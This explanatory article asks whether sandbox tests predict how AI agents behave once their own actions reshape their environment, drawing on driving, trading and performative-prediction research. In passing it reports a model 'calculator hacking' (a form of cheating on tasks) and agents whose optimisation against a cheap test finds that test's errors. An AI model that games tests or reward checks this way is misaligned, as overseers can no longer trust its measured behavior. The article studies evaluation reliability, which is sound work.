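# Can sandbox testing predict an agent's behavior once its own actions move the environment?

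## Sandbox tests and environments that respond

A sandbox test runs an AI agent in a closed environment, where its actions have no outside effect, to forecast what the agent will do after release. Developers test trading programs, self-driving software, shopping assistants and coding agents this way because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody and testers can run the same scene a thousand times. The forecast is difficult because a released agent's actions change the world that supplies its next inputs. A trading program might move a price and then have to trade at it, and a coding agent might overwrite a file that it will read an hour later.

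An *agent* is a system that observes, acts and observes again. Its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. Its *policy* is the rule, fixed or learned, that turns its observations into actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of what the agent has seen and done so far. The environment also has a rule, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next state given the present state and the agent's action. Most of the trouble with sandbox tests arises because the next state depends on the agent's action.

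Suppose an agent buys household goods for many families, and its policy is to buy the cheapest detergent with good reviews. On Monday the shop has forty bottles of the cheapest brand, and by Wednesday the agent has bought them all. On Thursday the agent buys a more expensive brand, picks a doubtful substitute, or reports that it failed. Its policy and parameters are the same as on Monday, but its own purchases have changed its inputs, and so its behavior. A sandbox test with a full shelf would show only what the agent does when the cheapest brand is in stock.

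In one sense, the environment did not change on Thursday. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a shift as a change in the rule that generates the agent's inputs. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees something new at every step, but a shift occurs only if someone replaces that rule, for example with random moves. By this standard, the emptying of the shelf was not a shift, because it followed the shop's ordinary rule that stock falls by one with each sale. So a sandbox that lacks this rule can mislead even if the world has stayed exactly as it was when the developers built the sandbox.

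A *sandbox* is a test environment cut off from the real world. Software engineers use the term mainly to refer to this isolation. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' files and processes, describes sandboxing as confining an agent's tools so that a wrong command does limited damage outside. A sandbox can still respond to what the agent does. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating language-model agents, each action updates the state of an isolated copy of the task, while the original stays untouched for the next run. An agent that deletes a file in the copy will find the file gone. But isolation removes everyone outside the sandbox, such as the other shoppers and the seller who changes prices.

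*ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds sandboxes for this kind of agent by exploring live online shops and generating frozen, resettable imitations of them. When it generates product-search tasks, it skips products that have no available variant, so that no task asks an agent to put an out-of-stock item in the cart. This is sensible for testing whether an agent can shop, but it leaves out how the agent responds when a product has sold out. Agents' success rates in the imitation shops came close to those in the live ones, which is good evidence about single shopping trips but doesn't show how an agent would behave when buying for ten thousand households.

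### From recordings to release

Tests differ in how much of the world can respond to the agent. In rough order:

1. A *replay test*, or open-loop test, uses recorded inputs that stay the same whatever the agent does. Traders call theirs a backtest: the program trades on old prices. Replay leaves out every effect of the agent's actions on what it sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, puts it in terms of states: replay scores a driving policy on the situations an expert driver got into, and a closed-loop test scores it on the situations it gets itself into.
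2. In a *scripted simulation* the agent's moves change its own position and view, while everyone else follows a script. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, renders fresh camera views for the car under test and lets all other cars repeat their recorded paths. This leaves out other people's reactions. A recorded car will drive straight through the spot where the tested car has stopped.
3. In a *reactive simulation*, or closed-loop test, a model of the world computes the next input from the agent's last action. The model can be a formula, a trained network or a language model in the role of a customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, uses the last of these: its simulated user writes each reply from a description of what the user wants and the conversation so far. What this kind of test leaves out is whatever the model of the world gets wrong.
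4. *Paper trading* combines live data with simulated actions. The broker Alpaca offers it to customers, and Alpaca's *Paper Trading* documentation explains that the system simulates each trade from real-time quotes and sends no order to an exchange. The documentation's list of omissions starts with market impact, the price change caused by a trader's own orders. A customer can even "buy" far more than anyone is really offering for sale.
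5. A *small live trial* takes real actions on a small scale, with a few users or a little money. It leaves out effects that need scale. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify that an AI system is safe, describes staged deployment, in which the developer widens the scope of release bit by bit, so that no single step brings an extreme change of conditions.
6. *Full release* leaves out only the comparison, since nobody gets to observe the same world without the agent. By then, of course, it is too late for a forecast.

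Paper trading is hard to place in this order. Its data are new, which rules out hindsight, but its prices, like those in a backtest, don't respond to the agent. The terms are also less settled than the list suggests. In driving research, "open-loop" means a test on recordings. The survey by Li and colleagues instead uses it for an agent that plans all its actions from the first observation, and calls tests on recordings "offline".

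The third kind varies widely in quality. Many driving simulators steer the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its time gap to the car ahead, so these cars react to little besides the vehicle in front. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaced the formula with a network trained on recorded traffic and compared both with the recordings. On one measure, how far the distribution of times to collision departed from that of real traffic, the formula scored 6.15 and the network 1.49 (lower is closer). But the recordings show how drivers responded to a car driven by a human, and a planner that drives differently may meet responses that no recording contains.

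### Three reasons why a test misses

An agent may do better or worse after release than in its test for three common reasons. The developers may have fitted the agent to the test. The world may have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent, which is *exogenous drift*. Or the agent's actions may have changed its later inputs, which is *environment response*. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this last process "auto-induced distributional shift". Its leading example is a recommender system whose choice of content changes its users' tastes or drives some of them away. The three causes call for different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

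The easiest example to construct is one where overfitting is the only problem. Suppose 1,024 trading rules each predict by coin flip whether a price rose or fell on each of ten past days. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, about one rule will get all ten days right and so have a perfect backtest. Over the next ten days, that rule will be right five times on average, even though the market hasn't changed and the rule has placed no orders.

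In real cases, it is harder to tell whether a backtest benefited from hindsight. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a critical review, examines a language-model agent named CryptoTrade. Its developers justify their choice of prominent cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although some of their tests cover 2023. If they picked the coins because they had grown large by then, the backtest had hindsight built in. The review could not determine whether they did. *QuantCortex* (2026), a paper on auditing backtests, concedes a milder form of the problem in its own work. The market histories were available during development, so independent evidence would have to come from a period kept aside or from the future.

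*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests the effect of drift alone. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, so any change in an agent's score comes from the redesign, which no agent caused. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to the redesigns. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after being fine-tuned on a single version. This is another case of overfitting, since a redesign hurts most where training has tied the agent to the old design.

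Studies that vary only whether the environment responds are rarer, because everything else must be held constant. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It ran four published driving planners, unmodified, through reconstructed street scenes twice, from the same starting states and among the same cars. In one run the other cars replayed their recorded paths; in the other they braked when something blocked them. Under replay, 195 of 656 episodes had a collision that was not the planner's fault, compared with 9 when traffic reacted. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded car ran into a tested car that had left its recorded path. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance.

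Replay made these planners look far more crash-prone than the reactive test did, whereas people tend to fear that an unresponsive test will make an agent look too safe. A test that leaves out the environment's response can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is. However, the experiment compares two simulations, and the researchers say nobody has tested whether their reacting traffic matches real driving.

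Most of the evidence mixes several possible causes of a gap between test results and later performance. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 32 AI trading methods through a backtest, moved the better ones to paper trading and gave real money to the best of those, keeping each method's settings frozen throughout. One neural network, TCN, gained 63% in the backtest on 2025 prices and lost 33% in paper trading between June and September 2026. A backtest on the same months of 2026 shows a similar loss of 35%, so execution explains very little of the collapse. Market impact explains none of it, since simulated money moves no real price. Overfitting and drift are harder to separate. The researchers promoted methods based on their 2025 results, which favors methods that were lucky that year. But the market had also turned, with Bitcoin falling about 8% in 2025 and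 rising 30% during the paper-trading months. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the loss came from each.

### What "predict" can mean

A claim that a sandbox predicts behavior can mean three things. The strongest is that it predicts the *level* of a score or failure rate, for example, that an agent will fail on 2% of its tasks. A weaker claim is that it predicts the *ranking* of several candidates. The weakest is that it predicts the *direction* of change, meaning whether a new version will do more or less of something than the old one.

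In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. They call accurately predicting the level of misbehavior the most ambitious measure of success, since a forecast that gets the level right also gets the direction of change right. For a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

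A sandbox with errors of that sort often still ranks agents correctly. If it adds ten points to every score, for example, the order doesn't change. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tests pairs of policies in real scenes and in simulated copies. When both policies do worse in simulation, it counts that as a change of rate, and it counts only a reversed or tied order as a ranking failure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found the same asymmetry when estimating agents' results on eight benchmarks from a selection of the tasks. On one benchmark, the estimated scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent, but the estimated order still correlated above 0.90 with the true one. Extrapolating from some tasks to all tasks is a much smaller leap than extrapolating from a sandbox to the world. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes testing a larger leap by judging benchmarks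 on how well their rankings predict rankings on cases outside the benchmark, but it has no results yet.

Environment response is a particular threat to rankings because it can affect some candidates more than others. Suppose a bold trading policy earns 10 in the sandbox and a cautious one earns 8. After release, the bold policy's large orders push prices against it and cost it 5, while the cautious policy loses 1. The cautious policy now earns 7 and the bold one 5, so the sandbox ranking was wrong. In the AETHER experiment of Li and colleagues, the four planners ranked in the same order with and without reacting traffic, even though the number of undeserved collisions in replay varied from 35 for one planner to 58 for another. But neighbors in that order were too close to tell apart, so the result is only weak evidence that rankings hold up when the environment responds.

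The direction of change from one version of an agent to the next is even easier to predict, because the two versions usually resemble each other and sandbox tests tend to have the same errors for both. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast depends on this resemblance, which weakens when the new version acts on the world much more than the old one did, for example by placing orders where the old one only gave advice.

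## How to define the gap between test and deployment

A sandbox forecast becomes less reliable as the new policy's effect on the world diverges from the old policy's. The theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models whose deployment changes the data used to judge them, makes this precise. For example, when an app forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the forecast is wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner founded the field in 2020 with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, and review it in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

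### The map from a policy to its data

Let $\theta$ stand for a policy's settings, which may be the weights of a neural network or, in a simple case, a single number. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that the policy meets after release. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of policy $\theta$ on a data point $z$, the policy's *risk* on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is its average loss there:

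$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Suppose developers recorded their data while an old policy $\theta_0$ was running. A replay test of a new policy $\theta$ on these recordings measures $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0))$. After release, the policy's risk is $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$, where $\theta$ appears twice because the policy both acts on the data and shapes them. The two are related as follows:

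$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0))\big]$$

The term in brackets is the response gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner admit that the equation is a tautology, but they use it to distinguish two ways a policy can do well after release. It can suit the data as they already were, which they call learning, or shift the data in its favor, which they call steering. A replay test measures only learning.

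A trader with one decision to make is enough to show all of this. The trader holds $\theta$ units of an asset. Each unit earns $12 - 0.5\theta$, because the trader's own buying raises the price. (The straight line is a simplification, since real price impact grows more slowly than the size of the order.) Holding $\theta$ units also carries a risk cost of $\theta^2/2$. After release, the payoff is therefore

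$$\theta(12 - 0.5\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 = 12\theta - \theta^2$$

The recorded prices come from a time when the trader held nothing, so $\theta_0 = 0$ and every unit in the replay earns the full 12. The replay score is $12\theta - \theta^2/2$.

| Position | Score in the replay test | Payoff after release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

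The best position in the test is 12 units, with a score of 72. But when the trader holds 12 units after release, each earns only 6, so the total of 72 equals the risk cost and the payoff is 0. The best position after release is 6 units, and the test ranks the three positions in the reverse of their order after release.

Choosing the highest test score makes the problem worse. The gap at position $\theta$ is $0.5\theta^2$, so the test overstates performance most at large positions, and a developer who searches for the best score ends up choosing a position where the test is least accurate.

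### A bound on the gap

The size of the gap depends on how strongly the data respond to the policy and how strongly the loss responds to the data. For the first of these, the theory uses a number called *sensitivity*. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of policies $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

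Here $\|\theta - \theta'\|$ is the ordinary distance between the two policies' settings, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance. If the two distributions are piles of sand of equal weight, $W_1$ is the average distance someone must carry the sand to turn one pile into the other. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the data don't respond to the policy, so the response gap is zero. In the trader's case, each extra unit lowers the profit per unit by 0.5, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

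The loss needs a similar number. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the loss of policy $\theta$ can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the data points move by an average distance of $w$, the average loss can change by at most $Lw$. Sensitivity limits $w$ to $\varepsilon\|\theta - \theta_0\|$, and putting the two together gives

$$\big|\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0))\big| \le L\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|$$

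For a trader with 12 units, a change of 1 in the profit per unit changes the payoff by 12, so $L = 12$. The bound is $12 \times 0.5 \times 12 = 72$, which equals the gap in the table. For 6 units, the bound is $6 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 18$, which also equals the gap. The bound is exact here because the trader's impact shifts every profit in the same direction by the same amount. In most problems some effects cancel, and the true gap is smaller than the bound. The bound limits only the size of the gap, so the test may overestimate or underestimate the payoff in deployment.

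The bound is guaranteed only when its conditions are met, and several of them often fail in practice. One is that the loss must change smoothly with the data. A driving score that counts a collision as 1 and a near miss as 0 jumps when the distance between two cars reaches zero, so no finite $L$ exists.

The data also have to change smoothly with the policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls this kind of restriction "patently false in practice" because people often act on a model's output when it crosses a threshold. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, a tiny change in the model can move a group of patients from 19.9% to 20.1%. These patients now get treatment, so their outcomes jump, and no finite $\varepsilon$ covers a jump of this kind.

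$\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the world after it has finished reacting to the policy, which can take time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's new model works. Suppose the trader's price impact builds up gradually, with half of the remaining adjustment happening each day. A position of 12 then pays 36 on the first day, 18 on the second and 9 on the third, falling toward 0. Even observing the real market for a day would therefore greatly overstate what the position eventually pays.

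Lastly, the distance between two policies' settings has to reflect a difference in behavior. For the trader, the distance is a number of units, but two neural networks with very different weights can behave identically, and the people affected usually see only what a model does. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the theory that measure the distance between the models' outputs instead. This is a more sensible basis for judging an agent, although it requires choosing which inputs to compare the outputs on.

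### Why developers rarely know the sensitivity

Developers can often work out $L$ from the definition of the loss, but not $\varepsilon$, which depends on customers, competitors or markets. To observe $\varepsilon$ directly, they would have to release several policies and record how the world responds to each. The result would cover only the policies they tried, and the experiment might be very expensive or unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a real-world dataset of this kind. Most experiments in the field take an ordinary dataset and add a formula for how people respond, so the researchers choose $\varepsilon$ themselves.

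*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) finds that old logs of predictions and outcomes generally aren't enough to work out the predictions' effect if one deterministic model made all the predictions. Suppose the trader's old program always bought 10 units after good news and none after bad news. Every large position then coincided with good news, so the log can't separate their effects. If the program had sometimes bought at random, the log would also contain large positions after bad news and small positions after good news. The paper also finds exceptions for deterministic models. For example, when predictions come in discrete steps while the circumstances vary continuously, a sudden difference in outcomes at a step can reveal the predictions' effect.

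More data from before release won't make up for this missing knowledge. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that when the response is known only to within an interval, some of the learner's error grows in proportion to that uncertainty, however many examples it has from before release. In the trader's case, suppose we know only that each unit lowers the profit by between 0.4 and 0.6. The payoff from 6 units then lies between 32.4 and 39.6, and the payoff from 12 units lies between a loss of 14.4 and a gain of 14.4. Another ten years of prices from a market without this trader would not narrow either range.

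*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) describes the direct measure as too hard to obtain and proposes an indirect one. A model should make similar errors on two similar distributions, so a difference in its errors indicates how far the data have shifted. This difference is easier to compute than a distance between whole distributions, but it still requires data collected under different deployed models. The method therefore makes $\varepsilon$ easier to estimate after a release but doesn't provide it beforehand.

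Another option is to build a model of the response from limited experience. In one procedure that Kehrenberg and colleagues review, the developer deploys a range of policies, fits a model of the distribution map to the results, and then searches for the best policy on the fitted model. A reactive simulation is such a fitted map, and it has two sources of error. Statistical error comes from having too few observations and shrinks as more come in. Misspecification error comes from choosing a family of models that doesn't contain the truth, and more observations won't remove it. For example, a straight line fitted to positions of 1 and 2 units might match them perfectly and still be far off at 12.

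### A stable policy and the best policy

When a released model disappoints, developers usually collect fresh data and train it again. In theory, this procedure goes by the name of *repeated risk minimization*. Each new policy is the one with the lowest risk on the data that the previous policy produced:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k))$$

If each unit earned $m$ in the last round, the trader's best position on those data is $m$, because $m\theta - \theta^2/2$ is highest at $\theta = m$. The next position is therefore 12 minus half the current one. Starting from 0, the trader holds 12, then 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and eventually settles at 8. At that position each unit earns 8, so retraining no longer changes the position, and the payoff is $64 - 32 = 32$.

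A policy is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk of any policy on the data that its own deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would have lower risk on the data that the other policy's own deployment would produce. The trader's stable position is 8, which pays 32, and the optimal position is 6, which pays 36.

Retraining reached a position of 6 in the second round and then moved away from it. When the trader held 6 units, each earned 9. On those data, a position of 9 scores 40.5 and a position of 6 scores 36, so retraining moves the trader to 9. But holding 9 units lowers the profit per unit to 7.5, and the payoff falls to 27. Retraining goes wrong because it treats the profit per unit as independent of the trader's position, which partly determines it.

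The trader couldn't detect this from the data at position 8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable policies to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Developers can check for stability using only data from the deployed policy, by fitting the best policy to these data and seeing whether it beats the one in use. They can't check for optimality this way, because data from one policy generally don't show how another would perform after its own release. So if a replay test on fresh data finds no better policy, developers can conclude at most that the current one is stable.

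Retraining doesn't always settle down. It converges to a unique stable policy if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, where $\gamma$ measures how sharply it curves upward around its lowest point. When $\gamma$ is large, even a slightly wrong policy is clearly worse than the best one, so a small change in the data can't move the best policy far. $\beta$ measures how much the loss's slope with respect to the policy's settings changes when a data point moves by one unit.

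The condition follows from tracking one change around the loop. If the policy changes by 1, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$. The slope of the average loss then changes by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves its lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this number is below 1, every round of retraining brings the policy closer to the stable one, $\theta_{PS}$:

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

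For the trader, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the position's distance from 8 halves each time, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. If each unit instead lowered the profit by 1, the position would alternate between 0 and 12. If each unit lowered it by 1.5, the swings would grow, and a trader starting from 4 units would go to 6, 3, 7.5, 0.75 and then 10.875.

Stability is a reasonable substitute for optimality when the response is weak. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues restates a theorem that the stable and optimal policies are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ must now hold for every policy under consideration. For a trader who may hold up to 12 units, this bound is 12, while the true distance is 2. The theorem thus guarantees little in this example, but it shows that the two policies converge as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

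Thresholds can leave no stable policy. Suppose the exchange publishes any holding above 7 units, and imitators then lower the trader's profit by a further 3 per unit. At 7 units or fewer, each unit earns at least 8.5, so retraining raises the position above 7. Above 7, each unit earns less than 5.5, so retraining brings the position back down. The trader eventually alternates between holding 4 units, for a profit of 32, and holding 10 units, for a loss of 10.

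A random mixture of policies can be stable where no single policy is. If the trader flips a coin between holding exactly 7 units and holding slightly more, each unit earns 8.5 half the time and about 5.5 the other half. The average is 7, for which the best position is 7, so a trader going by the data has no reason to change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, showed that several common training methods lead to such mixtures no matter how deployment changes the data. In their later paper, they reduce the number of deployments needed. For a convex loss, that number is roughly proportional to how many settings the policy has and grows slowly with the accuracy required.

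This is a large theoretical improvement, but each of these deployments is a real release. The paper notes that a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen a year, and that a modern neural network has billions of settings. A stable mixture ends the cycle of retraining, but it does not by itself make the policy good. The coin-flipping trader earns 24.5 on average, well below the 36 that a steady position of 6 would still earn.

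### When the world also changes by itself

So far, the trader's market has changed only in response to the trader. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add exogenous drift. In their model, the data in round $t$ come from a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

$P_t$ is a distribution that the policy can't affect and that may change from round to round. The weight $\alpha_t$ is its share of the data. With $\alpha_t = 0$ the setup is ordinary performative prediction, and with $\alpha_t = 1$ all change in the data comes from sources other than the policy.

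An outside component makes retraining more likely to converge because it dilutes the feedback. The condition becomes

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1 - \alpha_{\min})\,\beta}$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least half of the data always come from outside, retraining can cope with a response twice as strong. But when $P_t$ changes, the stable policy changes too, and retraining has to chase it.

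Suppose half of the trader's profits come from a source that pays 12 per unit whatever the trader does. The average profit per unit is then $12 - 0.25\theta$, and retraining settles at a position of 9.6. Each round shrinks the distance to that position to a quarter of what it was, instead of a half. If the outside source then drops to 6 for reasons unrelated to the trader, the average profit becomes $9 - 0.25\theta$ and the stable position falls to 7.2. Retraining takes the trader from 9.6 to 6.6 and then to 7.35. If the source keeps moving, the trader's position always lags behind the stable one.

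Lee and Zrnic measure how well retraining keeps up with a moving stable policy by its *regret*, the total extra loss compared with using each round's stable policy. They prove that this regret is at most a constant times the initial distance from the stable policy plus the total distance that the stable policy travels. They also ran a simulation with credit data on 30,000 people, in which a formula determined how applicants changed their features to get a better score. Regret was lower if a fixed outside component kept a large share, or if the share of a randomly changing one shrank quickly. So outside influence helps retraining when it is steady and hurts when it is erratic, at least under the formula they chose for the applicants.

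If the trader moves from 0 to 6 units and the profit per unit falls from 12 to 9, the cause might be price impact, a weaker market, or both. Running two slightly different policies at the same time helps separate these causes, because both policies face the same drift. Lee and Zrnic analyze a method that does this in every round and then moves toward whichever policy did better. In the original example without drift, positions of 7 and 9 pay 35 and 27, so a trader at the stable position of 8 would earn more by holding less. Positions of 5 and 7 both pay 35, which suggests that the best position lies between them. A lender can make this kind of comparison by splitting its applicants in half, but a trader can't split a market because both halves would trade at the same price.

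### From levels to rankings

The bound on the gap doesn't settle whether a new version is better than the current one. When the trader retrained on data from a position of 6, moving to 9 looked like a gain of 4.5 but resulted in a loss of 9. The opposite mistake occurs at the stable position of 8, where the data make cutting back to 6 look like a loss of 2, although it would bring a gain of 4.

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) studies this problem for self-improving agents, which repeatedly propose new versions of their policy, score them with a test that takes few resources to run, and deploy a winner. It defines *Improvement Fidelity* as the degree to which improvements in that test remain improvements after deployment. Only the updates that the agent actually proposes count, since an error about a policy that it would never propose does no harm.

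They distinguish three ways of calculating the improvement from an old policy $\pi$ to a new one $\pi'$. In these formulas, $\mathcal{M}[\pi]$ is the world that results from deploying $\pi$, and $J$ is a policy's value in a given world:

- The *direct* improvement holds the old world fixed: $J(\pi'; \mathcal{M}[\pi]) - J(\pi; \mathcal{M}[\pi])$. For the trader's move from 6 to 9, this is 4.5.
- The *actor* improvement lets the world react, so that each policy gets its value in the world it produces: $J(\pi'; \mathcal{M}[\pi']) - J(\pi; \mathcal{M}[\pi])$. For the same move, this is −9.
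- The *strategic* improvement also lets other agents adapt their own policies. If rival traders leave a position of 6 alone but respond to a position of 9 by taking another 1 per unit, the payoff from 9 falls to 18, and the improvement is −18.

A replay test can measure only the direct improvement. A reactive simulation can measure the actor improvement if it models the world well, but it cannot measure the strategic improvement if the simulated rivals never change their policies.

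If a test scores every policy within $e$ of its true value, it correctly shows whether an update helps or hurts whenever the true change exceeds $2e$. This is because the difference between two scores is off by at most $2e$, which happens when one score is too high by $e$ and the other is too low by $e$. For example, a test that was within 4 of the truth for every position would have shown that the trader's move from 6 to 9 was harmful, since the move's true loss was 9, which is greater than $2 \times 4 = 8$.

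High average accuracy doesn't offer this protection. Wang and colleagues prove this with a list of policies whose true values rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. The test scores all of them correctly except for two neighbors, whose values it swaps. With 100 policies, the average error is about 0.0002 and the rank correlation between the test and the truth is about 0.99999, which is nearly perfect by the usual standards. But if the agent always proposes replacing the better of the two neighbors with the worse one, the test wrongly approves every proposal.

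The example is stronger evidence about direction than about harm, because each mistake loses only 0.01. But a small average error can hide a serious one. Suppose a test scores 10,000 policies and gets all of them right except one worthless policy, which it gives the top score. The average error is 0.0001, but a search for the highest score may well pick the worthless policy. An agent that optimizes against a test tends to find such errors, much as the trader ended up at 12 units.

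Errors can change the decision only when the leading candidates are close. If the best candidate's true improvement exceeds every other candidate's by more than $2e$, where $e$ is now the largest error in any estimated improvement, it still scores highest in the test. If its lead is smaller, another candidate may score highest, but that candidate's true improvement is at most $2e$ below the best. A test with large errors can therefore be good enough when the policies' true improvements differ widely, even if it is useless when they are similar.

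### What happened in simulated worlds

All of the paper's experiments took place in simulation, so "deployment" means a simulation that takes more compute than the test and in which the surroundings react. The main comparison covers 90 decisions, 30 each in Leduc poker, Kuhn poker and Melting Pot. The two poker games are tiny versions with six and three cards, and Melting Pot is a collection of games for studying how several agents interact. In each decision, an agent could keep its current policy or choose one of a fixed set of updates. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the best choices in the test were among the best choices after deployment. The comparison allowed for ties, so picking one of several equally good options did not count as a mismatch.

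In a separate Leduc poker experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how long opponents had to adapt and counted how many updates that looked like improvements in the test made the agent worse. The share was 2.5% when opponents adapted for one step and 51.7% when they adapted for eight. It can rise without any change in the updates because opponents have more time to respond to them. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the response itself can reverse a ranking. However, in this two-player game one player's gain is the other's loss, so opponents have more reason to exploit a new policy than customers or other drivers usually do.

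Errors also depend on which updates the agent proposes. In another set of controlled simulations, the researchers made the proposals increasingly different from those they had used to check the test. The test's average error in estimating the size of an improvement was 0.26 higher under strong shifts than under weak ones. A test that did well on past updates can therefore fail when an agent starts proposing new kinds of updates.

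### Choosing what to evaluate

If the cheap test can't be trusted and the expensive one costs too much to run on every candidate, developers have to decide which candidates deserve it. Wang and colleagues propose a rule, PIVOT-KG, that spends the expensive evaluations where they are most likely to change the decision. ("KG" stands for *knowledge gradient*, an existing method for choosing the most informative measurement.)

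The rule uses earlier updates that have both cheap and expensive results to estimate how far off the cheap test usually is for each kind of candidate, how uncertain that estimate is, and which candidates tend to have similar errors. It corrects each new candidate's cheap score using this estimate. For each candidate, it then calculates how much an expensive evaluation would reduce the expected regret, divided by the evaluation's cost. Regret is the difference in value between the best available choice and the one selected, and keeping the current policy is always one of the choices.

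The candidate with the highest result gets the next evaluation. The old and new policies run from the same starting state with the same random events, so luck affects both alike. The result updates the estimates for this candidate and for others with similar errors, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Suppose candidate A has an estimated improvement of 10, B has 9 and C has 2, and each estimate could easily be off by 3. Evaluating A or B could well change the choice, but evaluating C would probably be a waste because C is unlikely to win whatever the result.

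The best result comes from HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator in which other cars react. Each decision had eight candidate maneuvers and enough budget to evaluate four. Across 120 test decisions, average regret was 0.0435 when the four were chosen uniformly at random and 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG, a reduction of 87%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.0300 to 0.0474.

This was the third attempt in that simulator, after a redesign. The two earlier rounds had five possible actions and a main budget of two evaluations, and neither found a clear difference between PIVOT-KG and random choice. With only one evaluation, PIVOT-KG did worse. The redesign added more candidates and doubled the number of decisions used to learn the corrections, and both changes could be expected to help PIVOT-KG. Together, the three rounds show that it can work well, but only under favorable conditions.

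Results elsewhere were mixed. With two evaluations per decision, PIVOT-KG cut regret from 0.046 to 0.009 in Leduc poker but only from 0.058 to 0.056 in Kuhn poker. In Melting Pot, average regret fell from 1.742 to 0.836, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.784 to 3.401, so the rule may have made things worse. It clearly made things worse in a secondary comparison there, in which opponents had less time to adapt and the budget was five evaluations. The result in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator, was also inconclusive, with an estimated gain of 1.89 and an interval from −1.29 to 5.49.

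The main difficulty seems to be noise in the evaluations, rather than which candidates are evaluated. PIVOT-KG evaluated at least one of the two decisive candidates in 97% of the 90 poker and Melting Pot decisions. But in the rule's model, the assumed noise in a single evaluation was, on average, about 14 times as large as the difference between the top two candidates in the sandbox test. One or two evaluations that noisy can't settle which candidate is better. More runs per candidate would reduce the noise but use up the budget that made a selective rule necessary. Even a precise evaluation helps only if it includes the environment's response, which the sandbox test left out and which is the part developers know least about in a real market or user population.

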